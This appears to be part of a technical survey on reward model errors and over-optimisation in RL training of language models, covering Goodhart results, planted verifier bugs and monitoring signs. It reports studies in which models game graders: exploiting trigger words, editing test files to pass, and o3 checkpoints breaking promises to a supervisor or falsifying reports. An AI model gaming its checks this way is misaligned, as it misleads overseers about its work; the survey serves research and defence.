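Lukas Fluri's summary of the paper illustrates this with a chatbot that should refuse to explain how to build a bomb. The chatbot could give a harmful answer in many styles, such as in another language or with a cat emoji in place of every space. At least one style will be rare in the training data, so a reward model could rate harmful answers in that style highly with almost no effect on its test error.

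Fluri and colleagues also show that for each task and each L there is a matrix M such that a distribution D is safe if and only if every entry of MD exceeds the permitted error times the range of rewards. But computing M requires the true reward function, which is what the designers are trying to learn.

### The same problem with a penalty

RLHF normally includes a KL penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting model, called the reference policy. Fluri and colleagues also prove a positive result for such penalties, but it is weaker. If the data cover every pair and the reference policy is not already optimal for the true reward minus the penalty, a low enough test error guarantees that the trained policy has lower regret than the reference policy, though perhaps only slightly lower.

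The negative result also holds with the penalty. If a deterministic policy has the worst possible true return and the pairs it visits are rare enough in the data, some reward model within the error limit makes training with the penalty produce a policy with regret of at least L. The pairs have to be rarer than before because the false reward must now be large enough to outweigh the penalty. A separate theorem covers RLHF with comparison data and a KL penalty. It applies if the reference policy gives every response a positive probability but, for every prompt, gives some bad response a very small probability. Fluri and colleagues expect this to be common because a language model concentrates most of its probability on a tiny fraction of the possible responses.

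A simplified calculation shows why the penalty does not prevent this. The KL divergence between a policy and the reference π₀ is the average of log(π/π₀) over the policy's own responses. Training maximises the average score minus β times this divergence. Suppose one bad response has a probability of one in a million under π₀ and a true reward of 0, while every other response has a true reward of 1 and is scored correctly. With β = 0.1, the trained policy gives the bad response 99% of the time if the reward model scores it at 2.84. This scoring error adds less than 0.000003 to the average error on the reference policy's responses. If the bad response is rarer under π₀, the score needed to produce the same result rises only logarithmically, while the response's contribution to the average error falls almost in proportion to its probability.

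A cap of 1 on scores would prevent this particular failure, because the bad response could no longer outscore the others. It would not fix every case. As *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) explains, the best policy under a KL penalty is the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score:

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(r̂(y)/β)

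The reward model's errors get the same weights, so responses that it overrates gain the most. Suppose 1% of responses have a true reward of 0 and a score of 1, and the other 99% have a true reward and a score of 0.5. All scores are within the cap, and the average error is 0.01:

| β | share of bad responses | average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| no training | 1% | 0.495 |
| 1 | 1.6% | 0.492 |
| 0.2 | 11% | 0.445 |
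| 0.1 | 60% | 0.200 |
| 0.05 | 99.6% | 0.002 |

These theorems concern the worst case. Fluri and colleagues treat the training of the reward model as a black box and do not estimate how likely training is to produce the harmful kind of error. Neural networks often do better than worst-case theory guarantees, and in a summary Fluri calls the results weak evidence that current methods are not ready for high-stakes use. The theorems do rule out certifying a policy by the reward model's test error alone, unless that error is extremely small.

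### Light and heavy tails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study what a KL penalty achieves when rewards have no upper limit. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They write the observed reward as U = V + X, where V is the true utility and X is the error. The penalty's effect depends on how often the error takes extreme values under the reference policy.

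An error X is heavy-tailed if P(X > t) falls more slowly than any exponential function e^(−ct) with c > 0 as t grows, and light-tailed otherwise. For example, a normal distribution is light-tailed, while a distribution with P(X > t) = 1/t³ for large t is heavy-tailed.

With a heavy-tailed observed reward, some policies reach any average reward at almost no KL cost. The proof raises the probability of rewards above a threshold t to c/t and scales down everything else. This adds at least about c to the average reward, since a share c/t of outcomes now exceeds t. The KL cost is roughly

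(c/t) × log(1/P(X > t))

For a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence approaches zero as t increases. With the 1/t³ tail, c = 10 and t = 1,000, the policy raises an event's probability from one in a billion to 1%, and the KL divergence is only about 0.15 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). At t = 1,000,000 it is 0.0003 nats, and the gain is still at least 10. With a standard normal distribution, the same gain would require a KL divergence of at least 50 nats.

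If the true utility V is light-tailed, these policies can raise the observed reward without limit while true utility stays at the starting model's level. Kwa and colleagues prove that the average of a light-tailed quantity can barely change when the KL divergence is close to zero. The reward error can still be large because KL averages the log of the coverage ratio, so a small divergence allows an enormous ratio on a small share of responses. At t = 1,000 in the example, the ratio is ten million.

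The theorem proves that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think an ordinary KL penalty is more likely to let both the reward and the divergence grow, possibly along with true utility. They consider it more dangerous to hold the divergence at a fixed value, as some RLHF systems do, because the policy can then gain most by making rare errors more extreme.

The result is much better when V and X are independent and both light-tailed, and V has no upper limit. The average true utility then grows without limit as β approaches zero. For example, suppose V and X are normally distributed with mean zero and variances of 1 and 4. The best policy under the penalty has an average V of 1/β and an average X of 4/β. At β = 0.5, the average observed reward is 10, only 2 of which is true utility, but weakening the penalty further raises both averages.

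Independence is essential here. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the error has a variance of 4 when V is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of utility. But the highest observed rewards come almost entirely from responses with V between −1 and 1, so selecting for them cannot raise the average utility far above 1. Independence also fails in the table of bad responses above, where the errors are bounded but all fall on responses with a true reward of 0.

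Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, report that when the goal and the error are both light-tailed, dependence between them does not change the nature of the effect. Kwa and colleagues' example shows that, for average utility, this is not true of every kind of dependence. The importance of the tail is less controversial. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, had already shown that it determines whether too much optimisation is useless or harmful.

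To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, Starling, which has 7 billion parameters, and a smaller model with 1.4 billion. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model were roughly normally distributed, and so were the smaller model's scores for random strings of tokens. The distribution of Starling's scores for random strings was ambiguous.

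Random samples rarely include extreme cases, so the researchers also searched for strings that Starling scored highly. The best string was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require 13.35 nats of divergence, and this would raise the average reward by only 0.026. With the same divergence, a designer could instead pick the best of about 1.7 million ordinary responses. These results suggest that the two models' errors are light-tailed, though the search covered a tiny part of all possible strings. They are not evidence of independence, an assumption that Kwa and colleagues think real reward models violate.

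A different penalty can prevent the failure caused by heavy tails. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) replaces KL with Rényi divergence, which penalises large probability ratios more heavily. For a broad class of tails, this stops the observed reward from growing without limit at a fixed divergence, but it does not ensure that the remaining observed reward reflects true reward. Clipping rewards also prevents unlimited growth, though it can distort a goal that really is heavy-tailed, such as profit from trading shares.

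### Why true reward can rise and then fall

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a geometric explanation of why training often helps at first and then does harm. It describes a policy by how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. The return is the sum of these frequencies weighted by the rewards. The achievable lists of frequencies form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, whose corners correspond to policies that never choose at random.

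Suppose a robot divides its time between cleaning the kitchen, cleaning the hall and standing idle. The true rewards per step are 1, 0.5 and 0, but the reward model swaps the first two and gives 0.5, 1 and 0. Training raises the score by the steepest route:

| | kitchen | hall | idle | score | true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 25% | 25% | 50% | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| no idle time left | 25% | 75% | 0% | 0.875 | 0.625 |
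| end | 0% | 100% | 0% | 1.000 | 0.500 |

At first, the robot turns idle time into work in the hall, which raises both the score and the true reward. Once it has no idle time left, it has reached a face of the polytope. It can raise the score further only by moving along that face, which means giving up time in the kitchen. The score keeps rising, but the true reward falls.

The angle between the two reward functions measures how much they disagree. Since the time shares always add up to 100%, only differences between rewards matter, so Karwowski and colleagues first remove the part of each reward function that cannot affect the ranking of policies. In the example, this leaves (0.5, 0, −0.5) for the true reward and (0, 0.5, −0.5) for the score, which are 60° apart. At 0°, both rank all policies the same. Below 90°, training that starts in the interior of the polytope always raises the true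 reward at first.

If the designers know that the angle is at most θ, they can stop before any loss. The rule is to stop when the next stretch of training would raise the score, per unit of distance moved in the polytope, by less than

sin(θ) × length of the score vector

The score vector (0, 0.5, −0.5) has length 0.71, so for θ = 60° the threshold is 0.61. The first stretch gains 0.71 per unit of distance and the second only 0.35, so the robot stops when it runs out of idle time, which is exactly at the peak. If the designers wrongly believed that the angle was at most 20°, the threshold would be 0.24 and the robot would continue to the end.

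Karwowski and colleagues tested this on small simulated tasks with 30,400 pairs of random reward functions. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. The stopping rule prevented every such fall, but it lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It loses reward because it has to guard against every true reward within the angle. If the reward model in the example had been right all along, the robot would have lost 0.125 per step by stopping.

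Early stopping also does not help a robot whose only choices are cleaning and a shower with a broken sensor. In this case the two rewards point in opposite directions, so even the first step of training lowers the true reward.

### Measurements of over-optimisation

The standard experiment comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements are expensive, so they let a large "gold" reward model play the part of the true reward. It labelled comparisons, and these served to train smaller proxy models. As a policy learned to please a proxy, the gold score rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, simple formulas fitted the gold score:

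- best-of-n sampling: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are fitted constants, and β is not the weight of a penalty. In the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. Adding a KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given divergence. It only made training settle earlier, much like early stopping, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the second formula also fits methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model.

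Recent experiments with newer reward models also found that higher accuracy did not always lead to a better policy. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained language models to judge which of two stories is better. Some judges reasoned before answering and others answered at once. The reasoning judges agreed more often with a gold model on a fixed set of stories, but when the judges were used to train policies, the ones that answered at once produced the better policy at its peak in seven of eight comparisons. A reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy also trained a better policy than a later version from the same training run with 82.3% accuracy.

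One policy trained by a reasoning judge reached a gold rating of 803 and then fell to 501. The ratings use the Elo scale, on which this gap means the gold model would prefer the earlier policy's story about 85% of the time. Strengthening the penalty did not help. Among five strengths tested with a judge that answers immediately, the weakest gave the highest gold rating, apparently because the others stopped the policy from improving.

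The evidence for a difference between the two kinds of judge is weaker than the evidence for the fall in ratings. The gold model answers without reasoning, so it may share biases with the judges that do the same. When Raychev and colleagues had a different model compare the stories, it chose those from policies with non-reasoning judges in 42 of 80 cases, close to chance. In one setting, 94% of the stories from such a policy opened with the same line, yet the gold model rated them highly. The policy may have learned to exploit the gold model as well.

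Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, use external benchmarks rather than a single gold model. In clinical counselling and creative writing, training on a reward model alone kept raising the score that model assigned, but benchmark results eventually declined.

More data postpones the peak, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the true reward a designer can gain grows roughly like

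√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Their theory treats responses as independent draws from a normal distribution. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and nothing is known about the rest, so the designer can do no better than find the best of those 2M. The expected maximum of that many normal draws grows like √log M. A separate argument shows that a divergence of K allows a gain of at most √(2K) standard deviations. K should therefore grow in step with log M, since a larger divergence only adds opportunities to exploit errors.

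They tested the formula with 600 to 300,000 comparisons from a gold model with 70 billion parameters. It fitted the peak gold reward closely, although log M without the square root did almost as well for the smallest proxy model. Over this range, the data grow 500-fold but √log M grows by only 40%. The trend persisted when random noise reversed 33.6% of the comparisons, though mostly those between similarly rated responses. The experiments reweighted or selected existing responses instead of training a policy, so they don't show how well the formula works in reinforcement learning.

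New data help more if they come from the current policy, because they bring the coverage ratio back towards 1. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) retrained the reward model over several rounds and found less over-optimisation each time, though the improvement levelled off after about three rounds.

Over-optimisation does not occur in every run. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), the reward was a language model's estimate of the probability that an answer was correct, on questions where an answer key could check it. The researchers compared the rewards with the key for all 25,600 answers that a 1.7-billion-parameter policy wrote during training. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy throughout, so the policy never found answers that the judge overrated on average. But the run lasted only 100 steps. In Raychev and colleagues' experiments with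 reasoning judges, which used a different training method, an 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 130 and a 4-billion-parameter one at about step 320.

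## Watching a training run for errors the agent learns to trigger

Checks before training cannot find every error, because an agent may discover a verifier's weak spots only after many updates. Designers therefore also need to recognise failure during a run. Such failures are clearest in experiments where researchers planted errors in a verifier and tracked both the true and the observed reward.

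### Errors planted in an arithmetic verifier

Egashira and colleagues trained two language models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check these sums exactly, so the researchers knew the true reward of every response. They added one kind of error at a time to the verifier. Runs lasted up to 500 steps, and at each step the model wrote four responses to each of 64 new problems. The table gives the share of test problems that the models solved in one attempt.

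| verifier | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| no errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| rejects correct answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| rejects correct answers that lack the marker | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| accepts answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
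| accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning. When the verifier rejected correct answers that used the formula marker, the models first stopped using the marker and then learned normally. In a more extreme test, the verifier rejected every response in English, so b was close to 1 at the start. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. OLMo learned to insert repeated English words, which caused the language detector to misclassify its responses. The false-negative rate then fell quickly, and both models improved after a longer delay. Random errors at the same rate would have slowed the whole run, because a model cannot learn to avoid them.

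Some of these runs had not caught up with the error-free run by the end of training. OLMo finished about 9 points below it when the verifier required the marker, and 13.5 points below it when half of all correct answers failed at random. A longer run might have closed these gaps, but more training cannot help if the model cannot avoid the error. Egashira and colleagues give the example of a verifier that rejects every answer in one subject, which leaves the model with nothing to learn from in that subject.

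Systematic false positives did more damage. The correct answer to the sum above is 79.637, so a verifier with a 10% tolerance accepts anything from about 71.7 to 87.6. When the verifier accepted near misses, the false-positive rate rose to nearly 1 by about step 50, meaning almost every wrong answer was close enough to pass. All four responses to a problem then usually had a reward of 1 and an advantage of 0, and learning stalled. The observed reward was close to its maximum, but the true reward plateaued well below that of the error-free run.

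Even the progress before the plateau may be smaller than it looks. Sampling more likely words more often raises the share of problems the untrained Qwen model solves from 20.6% to 53.3%, so much of the training run's rise to 69.2% could come from more consistent output rather than better arithmetic.

Egashira and colleagues then halved the accepted range, so that it covered only answers above the correct one or only answers below it. This verifier makes fewer errors at the start of training, yet the models ended up worse, especially OLMo. An invented example shows why. Suppose a model's answers scatter around a central value with a standard deviation of 5% of the correct answer. If the verifier accepts answers within 10% on either side, the model is rewarded most often when its answers centre on the correct one, and 95% of them are then accepted. If the verifier accepts only answers between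 the correct one and 10% above it, answers centred on the correct one are accepted 48% of the time and answers centred 5% too high are accepted 68% of the time, so the reward favours answers that are too high.

### Why "Certainly" stalled learning and "python" destroyed it

Either of these words guaranteed a reward, but the models did more than add it to their usual responses. With "Certainly" as the trigger, they began with that word and then mostly reasoned correctly. With "python", they wrote something that looked like a program, followed by made-up output, since they could not run it.

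To predict such outcomes, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a trigger t:

C(t) = average of A*(y) over all responses y that contain t

Here A* is the advantage a response would have under a perfect verifier. Suppose a model gets half its answers right, so correct responses have a true advantage of 1 and wrong ones −1. If three in four responses containing "Certainly" are correct, the word's conditional advantage is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. If one in ten responses containing Python code is correct, the conditional advantage of "python" is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8.

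They tested the idea in 51 further runs, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. The untrained OLMo model already used each phrase in 5% to 15% of its responses. Four of the runs illustrate the pattern:

| trigger phrase | share of responses before training | conditional advantage | true reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |
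| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

Phrases associated with correct answers led to a plateau, whether they were common or rare. Phrases associated with wrong answers led to collapse if they were common and did little harm if they were rare. The model trained on "reason step by" ended up repeatedly copying its instructions without answering.

Egashira and colleagues say that a rare, unhelpful phrase fades because the true reward does not reinforce it. This explanation is incomplete, since training uses the faulty verifier, which gives every response with the phrase a reward of 1. More plausibly, the phrase fades because it competes with correct answers, which also get a reward of 1. In the replicator model of GRPO that Rad and colleagues use, equally rewarded behaviors compete until one dominates, and the one that is more common at the start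 has the advantage.

Results with triggers that work only some of the time fit this account. When "python" earned a false reward in 80% of cases, the models learned much more slowly but did not collapse completely. Qwen's true reward fell at first and began to recover after about step 100. At 50%, where a correct answer earned twice as much on average as a wrong answer with the trigger, the models ignored the trigger and learned almost as well as with a perfect verifier.

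The verifier's error rate before training is therefore a poor predictor of what will happen, and so is the J threshold, which assumes that error rates stay constant. The outcome also depends on the model. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions, never wrote "python" during training, so that trigger did it no harm. But when the verifier accepted near misses, this model collapsed at most tolerances, while the two main models only reached a plateau. Models also responded differently to combined errors. When the verifier rejected English but otherwise accepted anything with "Certainly", Qwen switched to Chinese and so avoided the trigger, while OLMo collapsed.

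The main results held across three random seeds and in a model with 32 billion parameters. But they all come from one kind of arithmetic problem, and even the "rare" phrases appeared in at least one response in twenty. A trigger that a model writes once in 10,000 responses might behave differently.

### Errors in verifiers that people use

Similar collapses have occurred without planted errors. In one run that Gupta and Joshi describe, a language model was the judge, and 94% of the responses shrank to the words "Thought Process:". With another judge, which answered only yes or no, five of ten runs on mathematics problems collapsed, most of them to empty responses within about 170 steps. A checker for logic puzzles was deterministic, but its rewards still drifted away from the true rewards from about step 250.

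Natural errors can also be nearly harmless. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on MBPP programming tasks for 400 steps, using either the few original tests or about a hundred newer ones per task. The weaker original tests raised the training reward by 8.37 percentage points, but the model trained on them scored only 0.20 points lower on new tasks, and the statistical analysis made a loss of more than 0.75 points unlikely. The share of false positives was at its long-run level from the first steps and did not grow, even when Zhang doubled the training length. Two other small models showed no sign of a large loss or of a growing share of false positives.

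Nearly half of the false positives were programs with real bugs, so the tests did reward bad code. The difference from "python" is probably that the bugs had nothing in common. In the largest category, all 55 wrong programs were different. Learning to write one of them gains a model nothing on the next task, while writing "python" earns a reward on every task. The results come from small models and short programs, and a stronger model might find a trick that works across many weak test suites.

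### What happens when the answer key is wrong

A faulty answer key also makes the same errors every time, but it rewards a different wrong answer on each problem. Some researchers had concluded that such errors hardly matter. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) reported large gains for Qwen2.5-Math-7B from rewards that had little, no or negative correlation with the correct answer. In one experiment, the answer key consisted of the model's own wrong answers.

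Zhu and Kang found that many of the "wrong" answers in that answer key were right. Some problems had several valid answers, of which the original key listed only one. In other cases, the checking program had failed to recognise an equivalent expression. They used GPT-5 Pro to find all valid answers to each problem, compared these with the supposedly wrong ones, and removed the matches, which made up 16.4% of the dataset. The actual share of right answers may have been higher. In a first check of 20 randomly chosen examples, eight were right, which would happen only about 1% of the time if the share were 16.4%.

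The model trained with the remaining 12,769 wrong answers as its answer key scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than the one trained with correct answers, and 10.0 and 8.5 points lower on two sets of competition problems. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its final answer in a box, which suggests that it learned little from the wrong answers beyond the format.

The average loss over five benchmarks grew steadily with the share of wrong answers, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%. At 50%, Zhu and Kang compared ordinary GRPO with five modified algorithms, including the forward correction with the true noise rates and changes to clipping and problem selection. None gained more than 2 points on every benchmark, and all stayed 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO with a correct answer key.

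They also studied human errors in BIRD, a dataset for training models to turn questions into database queries. They checked 600 examples and corrected 372 of them. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original answers than when trained on the corrected ones. The forward correction did not reliably help here either.

Zhu and Kang call noisy data "destructive", which is fair for the database queries but too strong for a few errors in a mathematics key. Losing 1.5 points at 10% noise may be preferable to checking every answer. The result also doesn't contradict the experiments in which models tolerated random flips. Unlike random flips, a wrong key keeps rewarding the same mistake, and the model already tended to make these mistakes because the wrong answers came from its own outputs.

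### Why random rewards can raise test scores

Shao and colleagues found that random rewards raised the model's MATH-500 score by almost three-quarters as much as correct rewards did. Errors in the answer key cannot explain this gain, because random rewards do not use the key. If scores can rise this much without any information about correctness, a rising score is poor evidence that a verifier works.

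Shao and colleagues trace the gain to clipping. Once a word's probability has risen or fallen by more than a set limit, typically 20%, during an update, clipping blocks further change in that direction but still allows change in the other. Random rewards push words up and down equally often, so the pushes that clipping allows tend to return a word to its old probability.

Words that are already very likely are an exception. A word with an old probability of 0.85 cannot become 20% likelier, because that would be a probability of 1.02. Clipping therefore never has a net downward effect on such a word, and it has a net upward effect when the word has become much less likely. On average, training strengthens the model's strongest habits. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one such habit is to reason by writing code without running it. The share of responses containing such code rose from 65% to over 90%, and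 on these problems the habit was associated with correct answers. In the arithmetic experiment, much the same habit ruined both models. The habit's conditional advantage evidently depends on the model and the task.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, accept that clipping strengthens likely words but argue that the Qwen model was mostly recalling answers it had memorised. When shown the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On problems published after the Qwen model's release, both rates were 0%. Much of the apparent gain also came from adapting to the chat format, since the untrained model was far more accurate without that format.

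When Wu and colleagues trained the same model on newly generated arithmetic, only correct rewards brought steady gains. Random rewards made training unstable, and inverted rewards quickly ruined it. These results support the memorisation explanation but do not prove it. On the hardest of these problems, the model's typical words had a probability of about 0.5, where clipping's upward and downward pushes balance. The clipping account would therefore also predict little gain there, regardless of why the probabilities were that low.

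Other work leaves the cause unsettled. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also attributes the gains to memorisation. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that its own training data did not overlap with Qwen's, though this does not show that the test problems were new to the model. According to Gupta and Joshi, it also finds the clipping effect too small to explain the gains and reports gains in other model families. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), an OLMo-2 model was trained with random rewards on prompts made of meaningless strings. The outcome depended strongly on whether an instruction to solve a mathematics problem preceded the string. The rewards carried no information in either case, so the difference must come from behaviour that the instruction brought out.

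In all these explanations, training can strengthen what a model already does, whether or not the reward is right. A test score is more informative if the problems are newer than the model and if a second run with random rewards shows how much of the gain would have occurred anyway.

### Models that act on beliefs about the grader

The models in the arithmetic experiment had to find a trigger by chance before training could reinforce it. A more capable model might work out what the grader rewards and pursue it, even in a task it has never seen. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether training encourages this behavior. It studies four checkpoints (saved versions) of OpenAI's o3 model, all from one training run and without safety training.

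A model that acts to satisfy its grader behaves just like one that acts to help its users, as long as the grader rewards helpful behaviour. The researchers therefore trained two copies of each checkpoint on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards completing tasks and an OpenAI leadership that wants honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. The documents described only the preferences, not how a model behaves.

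Both copies then faced a programming task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although they needed it to finish. The table shows how often they broke the promise:

| checkpoint | grader rewards completion | grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| early | 40% | 24% |
| late | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before reading any documents, so it already behaved as if completing the task was what mattered. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar result.

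The difference could also have grown because the models became more sensitive to documents in general. To check this, Højmark and colleagues ran 14 coding evaluations in which two parties had conflicting but harmless preferences about programming style. The models increasingly sided with the grader against users, leadership and European law. When the grader was not one of the two parties, the results changed little during training. The evidence comes from one training run, mostly on short programming tasks, and the trend was much weaker in some evaluations than in others.

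Models that have learned to cheat show the same tendency. Højmark and colleagues examined a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to pass tests by editing the test files. In a test of one style preference, beliefs about the grader shifted its behaviour by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. For a second model, Kimi K2.5, the shift grew only from 2 to 15 points. The invented documents never mentioned editing test files, so the cheating models had apparently learned something broader than how to edit them.

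### Signs to monitor

The most direct warning is an observed reward that rises while the true reward does not. Designers can estimate the true reward by auditing a sample of current responses with a more reliable check. As long as the error rates a and b stay constant and sum to less than 1, the two rewards rise and fall together, with the observed reward changing 1 − a − b times as much as the true one. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, a rise of 0.14 in the observed reward should come with a rise of 0.20 in the true reward. If the audit shows no such rise, and neither chance nor a change in the mix of problems can explain it, the error rates have changed.

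The observed reward can be high even when a run is failing. In Zhu and Kang's experiment, the average reward was 149% higher with the wrong answer key than with the correct one, because the model already tended to give those wrong answers.

*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) defines two measures. The reward-correctness gap is the average observed reward minus the share of correct responses. The exploit rate is the share of responses that are wrong but still get a reward. Designers need both because false negatives and false positives can cancel out in the gap. If half the responses are correct, and the checker rejects 20% of those and rewards 20% of the wrong ones, the gap is zero but the exploit rate is 10%. A growing gap is more worrying than a large one. The weak tests that Zhang studied inflated the reward from the start, but the model did not learn to exploit them further.

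The same audits can show whether the error rates are drifting. Measuring them only at the start and end of training, as Gupta and Joshi recommend, is enough to report a result but not to stop a bad run. In the experiment with near misses, the false-positive rate was close to 1 after a tenth of the run. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which models began to exploit judges' planted biases after 68 to 478 steps. Frequent small audits are therefore more useful than a few large ones. For an 80% chance of noticing a rise in the false-positive rate a from 0.2 to 0.4, each audit needs about 80 wrong responses, or 160 responses if half are wrong.

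Falling diversity is easier to measure, since it requires no audit, but it is harder to interpret. Researchers often track entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next words. Entropy was 9% lower on average with the wrong answer key than with the correct one. But entropy also falls when a model correctly becomes more confident, and Gupta and Joshi advise against relying on it as a sign that training is going well. Similarly, if every response gets a reward on a growing share of problems, the model may have mastered them or found a trigger.

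Designers can learn more by auditing several attempts at each problem. The model that Zhu and Kang trained on wrong answers scored higher than the untrained model when each had one attempt, but up to 6.1 points lower when they had more. In the arithmetic experiment, Qwen trained with the "Certainly" trigger solved only 64.3% of problems in one attempt but 90.0% within 16, almost as many as after error-free training. With the "python" trigger, it solved 4.0% within 16. So after a plateau, it may be enough to repair the verifier and continue training, but after a collapse, designers probably need to return to an earlier checkpoint.

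Some changes are easy to see in the responses. A sudden switch to Chinese, the same opening words in every response or a sharp drop in length suggests that the model has found something the verifier rewards or penalises by mistake. Models that write out their reasoning may also mention the grader. On tests designed to bring this out, the o3 checkpoints mentioned it in 30% to 32% of transcripts. But they took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%, so someone reading only the reasoning would have missed some cases.

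Højmark and colleagues suggest that their measure could serve as an early warning, because a sudden rise in sensitivity to the grader may mean that training rewards something the developers did not intend. They have not yet tested whether it can catch cheating during a run, and each comparison requires two fine-tuned copies of a checkpoint.

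## Adding feedback that the agent does not select

In the failures described so far, the agent learns about a state's reward only by visiting that state, so nothing contradicts a faulty sensor. Designers can instead supply feedback that does not depend on where the agent is or what it does. If they have none, they can limit how hard the agent pursues high scores. Each remedy has a drawback, such as extra human judgements, slower learning or lower scores.

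### Learning about one state from another

Everitt and colleagues extended the corrupt reward MDP with decoupled feedback. An agent in state s receives a randomly drawn state s′ and a reading of the reward of s′, written r̃_s(s′), which may be blank. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent gets a reading only for the state it is in. With decoupled feedback, the house robot could learn about the shower while in the kitchen, for example by asking someone there.

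The smallest example has two states with rewards of 0 or 1, and the agent knows that at most one state is corrupt. A corrupt state can distort every reading the agent takes there, but not the readings it takes elsewhere.

| feedback | readings taken in state 1 | readings taken in state 2 | possible true rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| decoupled | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| ordinary | (0, blank) | (blank, 1) | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |

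Each pair lists the reward of state 1, then the reward of state 2. With decoupled feedback, the two sets of readings agree. If the true rewards were anything other than (0, 1), both states would have to be corrupt, which the limit on corrupt states excludes. With ordinary feedback, either reading could be wrong, so the agent can rule out only the case where both are wrong.

If the readings from the two states had differed, the agent could not have known which was correct. The general theorem therefore requires more readings. Let q be the largest possible number of corrupt states. For every state, the agent must be able to observe the reward either from a safe state or from more than 2q different states. At most q of those readings can be wrong, so the majority is right. If the agent can also travel between any two states, it learns the true reward of every state in finite expected time. The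 average regret per step of an agent that reasons about corruption then falls to zero.

Each state from which the robot observes a reward gets one vote, however often the robot visits it. Suppose only one state can be corrupt, and the robot can observe the shower's reward from the shower, the kitchen and the hall. A thousand readings of 1 in the shower count as one vote, and the readings of 0 from the kitchen and the hall outvote it. The majority vote over repeated rewards failed because all its readings came from the shower.

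The theorem gives only a weak guarantee about speed. Its proof bounds the learning time by 4D × A^(2D) × S³, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and D the expected length of the longest necessary trip. For a grid of 25 cells with four actions and D = 8, that is about 2 × 10¹⁵ steps. The bound assumes that the agent explores by moving at random, and an agent that plans its routes should need far fewer steps.

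### Evaluators who share a mistake

The theorem assumes that the error comes from where the agent takes the reading, not from the judgement of the state itself. This fits a short circuit in the shower, because a person in the kitchen still knows that showering does not clean the house. It does not fit the boat race, where the designers chose the wrong thing to count. A score counter that overrates the lagoon does so wherever the agent consults it, so every vote is wrong in the same way. Everitt and colleagues note that their impossibility theorem extends to this case, since an agent cannot distinguish an uncorrupted world from one where all states are corrupt in a consistent way.

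Adding evaluators therefore helps only if they make different mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading language-model judges make such correlated errors that together they count for only about two independent votes. A majority vote among nine independent judges can still be correct when four are wrong, but with two votes, one error is enough to prevent a correct majority.

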